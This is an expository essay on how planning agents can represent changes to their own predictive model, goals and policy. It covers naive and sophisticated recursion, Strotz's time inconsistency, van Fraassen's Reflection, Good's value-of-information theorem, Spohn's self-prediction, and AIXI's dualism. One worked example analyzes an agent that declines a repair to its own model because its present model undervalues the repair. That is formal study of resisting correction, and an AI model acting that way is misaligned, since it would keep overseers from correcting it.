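# How a planning agent can represent changes to its own model and decisions

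## How a planner evaluates its actions and leaves itself out

An expected-utility planner predicts the possible outcomes of each action, scores how good each outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest average score. The idea comes from decision theory, and much of artificial intelligence is based on it. When the planner makes a series of decisions, it must also consider its later ones, because the value of an action today depends on what the planner does tomorrow.

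The textbook method for evaluating actions assumes that the agent will reason tomorrow exactly as it does today. This assumption is usually harmless, but it fails when an action changes the agent, such as when a robot drives into a rock and damages the computer that makes its predictions, or a program rewrites its own goals. A planner whose calculation omits such effects can sacrifice its good judgment for a small reward and count the result as a gain. Finding a better calculation is a problem in agent foundations, the field that studies idealized mathematical models of agents. Economists encountered a similar problem in the 1950s, when they began to model people whose preferences change over time.

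### The standard recursion

At each step, the planner takes an action a and the environment returns an observation o. The history h is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy π, a rule that gives an action for every history the agent could meet. The agent also has a predictive model ρ, which gives the probability ρ(o | h, a) of each possible next observation. Some papers, including this one, call this model the agent's belief.

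A utility function u gives each history a number, with higher numbers for better histories. Everitt and colleagues keep this number between 0 and 1 at every step and add up the steps using a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1. The first step counts in full, the next counts γ times as much, and the one after that γ² times as much. With γ = 0.9, utility ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of utility now. Discounting also keeps the total finite, so at this γ an endless run of steps with utility 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

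Two equations then define the value of everything the planner might do:

V(h) = max over a of Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · [ u(hao) + γ V(hao) ]

Here hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o. Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a now, averaged over what might happen next. V(h) is the value of being at h before choosing an action. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation runs forward through a tree of possible futures to the last step, where no further value remains to add, and then carries the values back to the present. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* includes the utility of the current history in V, which changes only where that utility is counted.

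The method goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who called it dynamic programming. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) derived equations of this form from his principle of optimality, which holds that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be an optimal policy for the situation it produced. Comparing every possible sequence of decisions soon becomes unmanageable, and Bellman thought it virtually impossible when chance plays a part. With dynamic programming, the planner needs only a rule for what to do in the present state, because it can use the same rule again in the next one.

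### The second maximum is a prediction

Written out for two steps, with the utilities left inside the last bracket, the value of the best plan is:

max over a₁ of Σ ρ(o₁ | a₁) · max over a₂ of Σ ρ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · [ u₁ + γu₂ ]

The outer maximum represents the planner's decision at step 1, when it compares its options for a₁ and takes one. The inner maximum has the same form, but it represents a prediction, because the agent won't choose a₂ until step 2. To estimate how much value it will collect at step 2, the planner needs to know which action the agent will take then. It predicts that the agent will take whichever action has the highest value according to the planner's current ρ and u.

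Bellman's principle describes what an optimal policy looks like from any point onward, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will still be following one later. Naive recursion is planning that assumes the agent will still follow an optimal policy and will make all its later choices with its present model and goals.

The assumption is weaker than it sounds, and it copes with a good deal of misfortune. One of Bellman's own examples has a gold-mining machine that can break beyond repair. There are two mines, holding amounts x and y. In one, the machine extracts a fraction r of the gold with probability p and otherwise breaks; in the other it extracts a fraction s with probability q and otherwise breaks. The most gold the owner can expect is

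f(x, y) = the larger of p[ rx + f((1 − r)x, y) ] and q[ sy + f(x, (1 − s)y) ].

The equation multiplies the whole bracket, including future digging, by the chance of survival, so it accounts for each mine's danger to the machine without a special clause. Bellman's solution sends the machine wherever the ratio of immediate expected gain to breakdown risk is highest. Suppose one mine offers 10 units of gold at a 50% risk and the other offers 4 units at a 10% risk. The expected gains are 5 and 3.6, but the machine should go to the second mine because 3.6/0.1 is much more than 5/0.5. The machine is only a tool, however, and its breakdown does not impair the owner who does the planning.

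### A planner that damages its own model

A prize worth 10 is on the left or on the right, with equal probability. At step 2 the agent will pick a side, just after seeing a signal that indicates the correct side 90% of the time. At step 1 the agent can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take an action that gives a reward of 1 but damages its predictive model. If its model is damaged, the agent will ignore the signal and always pick left, certain that the prize is there. The example omits discounting (γ = 1) because it has only two steps.

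If the agent stays intact, it updates on the signal. When the signal points left, the probability that the prize is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Picking left then has an expected value of 9 and picking right has an expected value of 1, so the agent picks left. When the signal points right, the same holds with the sides exchanged. Staying intact is therefore worth 0 + 9 = 9.

Naive recursion scores the damaging action in the same way. It adds the immediate payment of 1, moves to step 2, considers each signal, and takes the larger of 9 and 1. The total is 1 + 9 = 10, which is more than 9, so the planner damages itself.

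The agent will actually collect less. It will pick left whatever the signal, and that pick is worth 9 if the signal points left and 1 if it points right. The signals are equally likely, so the average is 5, and the action is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The planner has given up 3 units of expected value while recording a gain of 1.

Scoring an action by how well the planner's later self expects to do makes the problem worse, even though it recognizes that the later self will have a different model. The damaged agent is certain that the prize is on the left, so it expects the full 10, and the damaging action now scores 1 + 10 = 11.

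| Model that picks a side at step 2 | Model that scores the pick | Value of damage | Value of staying intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 10 | 9 |
| Damaged | Damaged | 11 | 9 |
| Damaged | Present | 6 | 9 |

Only the last line matches what will happen. The planner should use the later model to predict the choice, because that model will control the agent when it chooses. It should use the present model to score the choice, because that model contains the planner's best information about where the prize is. This kind of planning is called sophisticated recursion, and general algorithms for it appeared in 2011 and 2012.

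The naive score is wrong even though every probability in it is correct, including the 90% for the signal. Suppose the action instead jammed the robot's arm, so that the arm moved left on either command. The robot would reach left every time, as the damaged one does, and collect the same 6, but naive recursion would now give the right answer. The model ρ predicts that the command "right" will move the arm left, so both commands have the same value after each signal, and the maximum over them averages 5. The formula can represent a fault in the arm through ρ, but it cannot represent a fault in the model that picks the command, because it assumes that "max" makes that choice. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that an agent whose world model includes self-modification can still rank its actions by a calculation that ignores it.

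The missing 4 units are the value of the signal. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer will always seek evidence that may bear on its decision and that it can gather without losing utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theorem assumes the agent updates by conditionalization, meaning that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. The damaged agent receives the signal but doesn't update this way, so naive recursion counts 4 units for evidence the agent won't use.

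Damage is often only a risk. If the action yields 1 and damages the model with probability p, its value is 1 + 9(1 − p) + 5p = 10 − 4p. This exceeds 9 when p is below 1/4, so a planner should take the action below that point and refuse it above. The naive score is 10 for every p, so a planner using it would accept certain damage as readily as none. A planner that relied on its later self's estimate would score the action at 10 + p, so it would prefer the action more as damage became more likely.

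A correct planner avoids damage to its model only when the damage would lower its expected total reward. If the action gave a reward of 5 instead of 1, taking it would be worth 5 + 5 = 10 even if damage were certain, and the planner should take it. If the signal were right only half the time, losing the ability to read it would not lower the expected reward. The value of an accurate model here depends on the later choices the agent would use it for.

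### Why the present model keeps the score

The planner uses its present model to score a choice that a different model will make. People sometimes reasonably defer to their future selves, who usually know more, but the damaged agent became certain because something broke. If the planner treated this certainty as evidence of success, any change that convinced the agent it was about to win would score as highly as winning, and the planner would have an incentive to seek such changes.

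However, scoring actions by the present model preserves the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a milder form of the defect, and its model treats the signal as noise. It can accept a repair that takes 1 off its total and makes it follow the signal from then on. Its present model values any pick at 5 whatever the signal, so the agent scores the repair at −1 + 5 = 4 and leaving things alone at 5, and it declines the repair. The repair was actually worth −1 + 9 = 8.

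An agent can evaluate a repair correctly if its present model contains evidence about repairs. For example, an agent that has seen repaired machines find the prize nine times in ten can give the repair its true score of 8 without understanding how those machines read the signal. But the standard recursion doesn't supply this evidence. Hibbard argues that agents built on the recursion cannot adequately evaluate actions that improve them, because an agent with limited computing power cannot work out what it would conclude with more, and the environment keeps changing while it tries.

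### Changes to the model, the utility function and the policy

The action in the prize example changes the agent's predictive model but not its goal, which is still to get the prize. Other actions can change the goal. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch discusses a planner that optimizes for its present goals and acts as if it would keep them. He points out that it will aim at opportunities it predictably won't take later. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a small game in which the agent sends A or B twice. By the agent's present goals, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two moves, a program swaps the values of AA and AB.

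A planner using naive recursion sends A, expecting to send A again and collect 10. At the second move it has its new goals and sends B, which gives AB, the worst outcome by its original goals. Using the later agent's evaluation doesn't help, because the later agent rates AB 10. A planner that predicts the second move from the later goals but scores the outcome by its present ones sends B first. The later agent then prefers BB to BA, so this planner gets 1 by its original goals, while the others get −1.

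An action can also change the policy directly, without changing the model or goal. Suppose a fault in the robot's software makes it output "left" when its calculations favor "right". The loss is again 4 units. But this later agent would correctly estimate its prospects at 5 if it evaluated the policy it was actually following, because it has the same ρ and u as the planner. The danger in relying on the later self's estimate comes from changes to the model or the goals.

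The three kinds of change can be treated alike when predicting what the agent will do. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, and note that all such events change the agent's future policy. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent intended the change. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) treats the discount factor as another part of the agent that helps determine its policy, and it makes only a small correction to the mathematics. The usual rule for the probability of a future gives an action probability 1 if π(h), the agent's policy applied to the history, selects that action. The paper replaces π with πₜ, the policy the agent will have at time t.

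Still, it is useful to distinguish the kinds of change, because results about one don't automatically apply to the others. Everitt and colleagues formally model changes to the policy and to the utility function, and they assume that the predictive model stays sound throughout. The damaged agent in the prize example fits their setting only if we describe its new habit of picking left and leave out its new certainty.

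### Learning is a different matter

Learning also changes how an agent acts, but this doesn't break the recursion, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. As the history grows, the output can change while the rule stays the same. Everitt and colleagues apply this to SARSA and Q-learning, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that revise their estimates of how good each action is as rewards come in. The table of estimates used to choose actions keeps changing, but one fixed procedure computes every version of it from the history, so by their definition the algorithm never modifies its policy.

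Ordinary planning already accounts for learning. Naive recursion gives the intact agent a value of 9 on the assumption that the agent will see the signal and update on it. The conditional probabilities in ρ contain this update in advance.

Comparing the agent's current probability with the average it expects to have later separates the two cases. Before the signal arrives, the intact agent expects its probability for "left" to become either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, its current probability. Conditionalization always keeps this average equal to the current probability, so an agent cannot predict that evidence will push it in a particular direction. The damaging action moves the probability from 0.5 to 1 whatever happens, and the planner can predict this.

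Because the damaging action is itself part of the history, the agent could have followed a single rule all along, such as "update on the signal, unless the history contains that action, in which case pick left". Formally, an agent with this rule would never have changed. A large enough rule can absorb any modification that the history records, so the distinction between learning and self-modification depends on which rule the planner's calculation attributes to the agent. Updating by that rule is learning, and any other effect of the agent's action on its later model, utility function or policy is self-modification.

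### Dualistic and embedded agents

The forecast inside the recursion would always be correct if nothing in the world could modify the agent. Models that assume this describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and is affected by it only through observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without fear that the game will rewrite the player. They are describing AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter devised, which plans by the nested maxima and averages shown above. AIXI adapts its actions to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

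In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) name the player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy is made of the same material as her surroundings, so they can change her, and she can change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded and list what distinguishes them: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of their environment.

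Like Emmy, any real machine is part of its environment. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) note that outside forces might observe or interfere with a real system's internal operations. They add that such a system may eventually want an architecture spread over many computers, in which no single object is "the agent". Mathematical models have been slow to account for this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes a clean separation between agent and environment as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning.

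Embedded agents face a difficulty that dualistic agents avoid. Emmy's next action is a fact about the world, and she might know it before she acts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she then can't use conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives. If she is certain she won't take action A, then P(A) = 0, so the probability of any result B given A is P(B and A)/P(A), which is 0/0. The prize calculation avoids this problem. It leaves the present action open, predicts the later pick as a fact, and needs a value only for the predicted pick.

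The other difficulty is deciding where the agent ends. When the robot's arm jams, naive recursion gives the correct value of 6 if the agent's action is defined as the command it sends. If the action is instead defined as the arm's movement, the joint becomes part of the agent, so the same fault is a change of policy and naive recursion gives 10 again. Tětek and colleagues, citing Demski and Garrabrant, doubt that anyone can define self-modification for an embedded agent, since there is no clear conceptual boundary between it and its environment. They keep the dualistic framework for their own analysis and add special actions that the agent uses to choose its next policy.

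## Decision theory for agents who expect to change, from 1955

Economists first encountered the problem in people who make sensible plans and then abandon them. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who chooses the best plan for consuming a fixed stock over time. He concluded that the person would generally not follow the plan when reconsidering it later, even if everything had turned out as expected.

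The reason is how people discount the future. In Strotz's model, the best plan at time τ maximizes

∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it gives, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. As time passes, u stays the same but λ shifts forward with the present, so the relative weights of two future dates can change as they come closer. Strotz proved that they stay the same only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. The discount factor γ in the standard recursion has this form, so a planner that uses it never changes its mind merely because time has passed.

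Strotz supposed that most people start out with a discount function that gives extra weight to the near future. For example, a reward might have a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. On Monday, a woman learns that she can either take 6 units on Tuesday or wait until Wednesday for 10. On Monday, the 6 units are worth 3 to her and the 10 are worth 4, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 6 units are worth 6 and the 10 are worth only 5, so she takes the 6, even though she has learned nothing new.

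### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

According to Strotz, someone who foresees this conflict can either precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it, or plan consistently, by looking for the best plan among those she will actually follow. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond contrasted naive choice, which ignores future changes of taste, with sophisticated choice, which predicts them.

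Suppose that on Monday the woman can pay 0.5 units to lock in Wednesday's 10. By Monday's weights the 10 is worth 4, so locking it in is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A naive planner thinks she can get the full 4 by waiting, so she doesn't pay. A sophisticated planner predicts that without the lock she would take the 6 on Tuesday, which is worth only 3 to her on Monday, so she pays.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third approach, called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out even if she would later prefer something else. A resolute planner leaves the choice open and waits.

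| Planner | Monday | Tuesday | Value expected on Monday | Value obtained, by Monday's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Leaves the choice open | Takes the 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Pays for the lock | Has no choice | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Resolute | Leaves the choice open | Waits for the 10 | 4 | 4 |

The sophisticated planner uses sophisticated recursion, but her foresight helps only because she can buy the lock. Without the lock, she would also end up with 3, and her only advantage over the naive planner would be that she expected it.

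Discounting is only one of many sources of such conflicts. McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), points out that the technical parts of Strotz's article mostly deal with the special case in which people overvalue consumption in the near future. A sudden change of desire can create the same kind of conflict. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. A change of taste doesn't always make a plan fail, however. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls people's preferences effectively consistent when their tastes change but they never revise the plan.

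Sophisticated choice can still lead to an outcome that the agent ranks below another at every moment. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who wants to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break. She ranks one episode first, none second and two last. After the first episode, she will temporarily rank two first, one second and none last. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would watch a second episode after the first, so she watches none. Yet she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break.

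Resolute choice would give her the single episode, but it's hard to say why she should stop when the moment comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent can choose against her all-things-considered preferences just to follow an old plan. If she cares about keeping commitments, her values for the outcomes should already reflect that. In the Monday example, if breaking a plan on Tuesday reduced an outcome's value to her by more than 1 unit, taking the 6 would be worth less than 5 to her and she would wait. A sophisticated planner would predict this and leave the choice open, so no separate theory of resolution is needed.

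The philosopher David Gauthier defended resolution by evaluating whole strategies of deliberation instead of single actions. He proposed that an agent should keep a resolution if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made one. The television viewer's resolution passes this test, because even after the first episode she prefers watching one to watching none. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* replies that the test favors the viewer's earlier preferences. The best strategy by her preferences after the first episode would be one that let her watch two. Gauthier's argument requires a fixed standard for comparing strategies, but temptation changes the preferences that provide that standard.

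This objection also affects sophisticated choice, which scores outcomes by present preferences. A planner can trust its present model over a damaged one because the present model reflects better information, but it has no such reason to favor its present tastes over later ones. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each giving most weight to his own interests. He thought the usual idea of respecting a consumer's choices had no clear meaning here, since it doesn't specify which brother's choices to respect. Sophisticated choice determines what an agent should do given its present goals, but not whether those goals should take priority over its later ones.

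Hammond used sophisticated choice to argue for expected utility theory. He showed that only an agent who maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization can be sure of carrying out any plan that looked best at the start. Defenders of other decision theories, including McClennen, responded by rejecting sophisticated choice and adopting resolution. Hammond's argument shows why an agent that expects a fault in its own updating can't rely on its best plan, but it doesn't provide a way to prevent the fault.

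Sophisticated choice is also demanding because the planner must predict every later decision in the tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents who cut the tree short and assign subjective values to the branches they leave out. Such an agent can account for later changes in itself only to the extent that those values reflect them.

### When to trust a future belief

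People have more reason to defer to their later beliefs than to their later tastes, because they usually expect to learn things. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for this called Reflection. Write P₀(A) for a person's present credence in a proposition A, meaning how probable she thinks it is, and P₁(A) for her credence at some later time. Reflection requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

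If an agent supposes that she will later have credence r in A, her current credence in A on that supposition should be r. Her current credence must therefore equal her expected future credence, as it does for any agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence.

Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who violates a rule will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. David Christensen's 1991 counterexample involved an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people believe they can fly. If a woman is sure that she will take the drug tomorrow and will then be 90% confident that she can fly, Reflection requires her to be 90% confident of it today.

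If she sensibly keeps her credence at 1%, a bookmaker can exploit her. Today she sells him, for 1 unit, a ticket that pays 100 if she can fly. Tomorrow, after taking the drug, she buys an identical ticket from him for 90. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses 89 whether or not she can fly. Raising her credence to 90% today would avoid this loss, but she would then think it fairly safe to step off a roof. Like Ulysses, she would do better to arrange in advance not to trade while the drug is working.

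Forgetting also violates Reflection, even without a drug. Someone who is certain today that she ate eggs for breakfast may expect to be unsure of it in a year. Her expected future credence is then below 1, but this gives her no reason to doubt it now.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs explains why these examples also worried people who had no interest in Reflection. Philosophers had defended conditionalization with the same kind of Dutch book argument, and if that kind of argument could support a false principle, it might not justify conditionalization either. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) offers a way to separate the two arguments. The one for Reflection depends on doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Without these assumptions, an agent who conditionalizes doesn't face a sure loss even if she violates Reflection, but an agent who uses another updating rule still does.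 The woman in the drug example loses money because tomorrow she will change her credence without evidence.

Later versions of Reflection therefore limit which future selves an agent should defer to. Briggs restricts the principle to agents who are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Agents who doubt this need a more general rule that corrects for the distortion they expect. In a reply to critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, van Fraassen (1995) also generalized his principle and defended it without Dutch book arguments.

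The correction can be partial. Suppose a woman thinks A is 50% likely, and there is an even chance that someone has drugged her coffee. If her coffee is drugged, tomorrow she will be 90% confident of A whether or not it is true. If it isn't, she will see good evidence and end up at either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Her credence will be 90% with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The probability that her credence will be 90% and A is true is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. So if she learned today only that she would be 90% confident tomorrow, her credence in A should become 0.475/0.75, or about 63%. Her later belief is still evidence for A, but weaker evidence than it will seem to her tomorrow.

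### When free information does harm

An agent that expects to misuse evidence may be better off without it. This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The proof is short. Let a* be the best action without the evidence, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a after the agent conditionalizes on evidence e. Then

EU(a*) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(a* | e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

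The equality holds because averaging a*'s value over the possible evidence gives its original value, provided that looking at the evidence doesn't itself lower the agent's utility or affect the outcomes. The inequality holds because the best action given the evidence is always at least as good as a*. If some possible evidence would make another action strictly better, the information has positive value.

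The right-hand side is the expected utility of an ideal response to the evidence. For it to be what the agent will actually get, the agent must conditionalize, keep its present utilities, and choose the best action by both. If it will instead choose some other action d(e), looking is worth

Σₑ P(e) · EU(d(e) | e)

which can be less than EU(a*), since nothing guarantees that d(e) is as good as a*.

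For example, an agent can take a safe option worth 6, or a gamble worth 10 if A is true and 0 if it's false. A has a probability of 0.5, so the gamble is worth 5 on average and the agent should take the safe option. A free test for A is right 80% of the time. The gamble is worth 8 after a positive result and 2 after a negative one, so a sound agent gambles only after a positive result. With the test, it gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 on average, which is 1 more than it would get without the test.

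Now suppose that the agent will be confident of A after any result. It will always gamble, for an average of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If it foresees this, it should refuse the free test and would even give up as much as 1 unit to avoid it. The same holds for an agent that will read the result correctly but will have acquired a taste for gambling by then. Smaller mistakes can be harmless. An agent that took the test to be only 70% accurate would still gamble after a positive result and play safe after a negative one.

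Some healthy agents also avoid free information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory may pay to avoid evidence because they foresee that it would lead them to make choices they now disfavor. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends paying to avoid evidence by distinguishing what is rational to believe from what is rational to do. But an expected-utility maximizer has reason to avoid free evidence that wouldn't itself affect the outcomes only if it expects to change in some way besides learning.

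### Whether an agent can predict its present choice

A sophisticated planner assigns probabilities to its own later actions. Some decision theorists argue that an agent can't do this for the action it's deciding on now. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn defended it in 1977, stating it as the principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts.

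One argument for the principle relies on the traditional link between credences and bets. Suppose a woman values going out at 5 and staying in at 4, and someone offers her a ticket for 1 unit that pays 3 if she stays in. The net gain of 2 would make staying in worth 6, so she buys the ticket and stays in. She would be just as willing to pay 98 for a ticket that paid 100, since she would again gain 2. Normally a buyer must be at least 33% sure of winning to take the first bet and at least 98% sure to take the second. But she would buy either ticket because she can make sure she wins. Spohn and Levi inferred that she has no betting rate for her own choice, and so no credence in it. The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2002 that this argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. The offer changes what she will do, so her response to it can't show what she expected to do before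 it was made.

Levi also argued that predicting its own choice would deprive an agent of its options. An agent that knows its own preferences and is sure it will choose rationally can work out that it won't take an inferior option. If it's certain of this, that option is no longer open to it, and the advice to choose the best available option becomes empty. The same kind of certainty causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle in agent foundations about an agent that reasons about its own choice. But the argument has much less force against an agent that is only 70% sure what it will do, since its other options remain open.

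Spohn's other argument was that such probabilities have no use. An agent compares two actions by what would follow from each, and the probability that it will choose one of them doesn't affect the comparison. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both of Spohn's arguments in 2002 and thought this one was stronger, but he concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Joyce agreed that beliefs about one's present action do nothing to justify it, but held that people need these beliefs because they are part of how deliberation leads to action. In 2016, Alan Hájek rejected the main arguments for Levi's thesis and defended assigning probabilities to options during deliberation.

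The ban also rules out some of the agent's other probabilities. Suppose the woman thinks her friend will be pleased with probability 0.9 if she goes out and 0.3 if she stays in. If she also thinks the friend will be pleased with probability 0.6 overall, she is committed to a probability of 0.5 for going out, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. To avoid this, she must have no overall probability for her friend's reaction until she decides. Spohn accepts this consequence for ordinary decision models and replaces the single set of probabilities with a separate set for each course of action.

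The objections to self-prediction are weaker when the choice lies in the future. On Monday, the woman who discounts steeply can bet on what she will do on Tuesday, and if she can't bind herself after betting, she can't use the bet to settle the matter at once. She can also use her prediction to decide whether to buy the lock. If she thinks she will wait with probability q, leaving the choice open is worth 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q, so she should pay for the lock only if q is below 0.5.

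### Putting future decisions inside the model

Spohn (2012) later came to a similar view in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He asks why an agent that can predict other people's actions shouldn't also predict its own future actions, especially since it has more data about itself. He recommends predicting both in the same way, by first predicting the beliefs and desires that will produce the action and then using decision theory to work out the choice.

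Spohn therefore adds decision states to the model. An ordinary decision graph contains the agent's possible actions and the events it doesn't directly control, with arrows from causes to effects. In his reflexive decision graphs, each action has a decision state as its only direct cause. A decision state consists of the agent's probabilities and utilities at the time it decides, and the intention that results from them. The beliefs and desires in a later state can differ from the present ones in any way, and Spohn explicitly allows forgetting and changes of preference. In the Monday example, the graph would contain a decision state for Tuesday with Tuesday's weights, and this state would cause her to take the 6.

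The graph also shows which plans are possible. Spohn gives the example of someone who has lost his glasses. The ideal plan is to search the office if the glasses are in the office and the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An action can depend on the world only through what the agent believes when it decides. For the same reason, a planner that foresees damage to its model can't simply plan to respond correctly to evidence after the damage.

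In this model, the old principle still holds for the present choice. The agent knows its current decision state with certainty, so the full model implies probabilities for what it's about to do. But Spohn shows how to remove that state, and every probability that follows from it, to recover an ordinary decision model. This smaller model contains everything the agent needs to choose, but no probabilities for the actions it's now deciding on. It keeps the later decision states, so the agent can still predict its later actions.

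Removing the present state also avoids a circularity. If the agent's model of its decision had to include everything in its mind, the model would have to include itself. In Spohn's account, the present state represented inside the model is only part of the full model, and it leaves out the agent's knowledge that it is in this state.

Spohn uses the theory to reach controversial conclusions. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers someone $10,000 to form, by midnight, the intention to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check the intention, and he gets the money whether or not he drinks. Once the scan is over he has no reason to drink, so it seems that he can't honestly intend to. Spohn replies that the decision can happen before midnight and cause both the scan result and the drinking. On Spohn's view, the person should compare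 the $10,000 with a few hours of illness, decide to drink, and then do so without reconsidering.

This answer depends on ruling out a second decision in the morning. Spohn argues that someone who expects to decide again hasn't really decided, so the graph can contain only one decision for each action. But anyone who doubts that an agent can be resolute will also doubt that making the first decision rules out the second. Spohn extends the argument to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. This requires him to suppose that the agent was committed to its choice before thinking about it, which he concedes may be the weak part of his account.

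Spohn's agent believes it will stay rational, which is the more important restriction for an agent that might suffer damage. It assigns a probability of 0 to any action that would be irrational given the beliefs and desires it will have at the time. The model can therefore represent a later self that is wrongly certain where a prize is, because that self would still choose sensibly given its beliefs. If a faulty program outputs "left" when its calculations favor "right", the model can't treat that output as an action. Spohn classes behavior outside rational control, such as avoiding a frightening path, as an event that the agent must take into account, like the weather.

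Spohn's theory also lacks a general rule for choosing. He said he didn't know which rule would be right in general, and he thought nobody did. He does sketch a procedure that starts with the last decision state, finds the best action there, and works backward to the present. This is sophisticated choice, except that the agent can also settle several actions at once, as a resolute agent would.

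## AIXI and damage to the agent, from 2000

AIXI is the best-known ideal agent in artificial intelligence. Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence that would leave a designer almost nothing to choose. It plans exhaustively, and its predictive model can learn any environment that a computer program could simulate. Spohn's agent predicts its later decisions from the beliefs and desires it will have when it makes them, but in AIXI's formula every later choice is simply optimal. A machine that followed the formula might therefore wreck its own computer and expect to keep working as before.

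### How AIXI predicts and plans

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It tries to collect as much total reward as it can up to a final step m. Each of its hypotheses is a program that reads the actions and gives probabilities for the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter write the probability under a hypothesis ν as

ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

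The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so the program has to produce only the percepts. It reads the actions only up to step t before producing the percept for that step, so the percept can't depend on later actions.

AIXI considers all such programs at once and takes a weighted sum of their predictions:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. AIXI updates these weights by conditioning on its percepts. Suppose one hypothesis takes 3 bits and another takes 5, so their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If the shorter one gives each of the next three percepts a probability of 1/2 and the longer one predicts all three with certainty, their weights become proportional to 1/64 and 1/32, and the longer one now has twice the weight of the shorter. As long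 as the true environment is in the sum, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it actually produces.

At step k, AIXI picks the action aₖ that maximizes

Σ over eₖ · max over aₖ₊₁ · Σ over eₖ₊₁ … max over aₘ · Σ over eₘ of ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) · [ rₖ + … + rₘ ]

This is the standard recursion without the discount factor, written out to the last step, with ξ as the predictive model and reward as the utility.

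### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses don't have to be strictly computable, as long as a program can approximate their probabilities from below, getting closer the longer it runs. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute. To choose between two actions, it must compare their values, and a program can only approximate each value from below. The action that looks better after a billion steps of calculation may later turn out to be worse, so the program can never safely stop and choose. A world that contains a machine running AIXI exactly is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the full history of actions and percepts comes from a process AIXI can't represent, which means the problem of learning that history is not realizable. Reflective versions of AIXI solve this problem by using a more powerful class of hypotheses.

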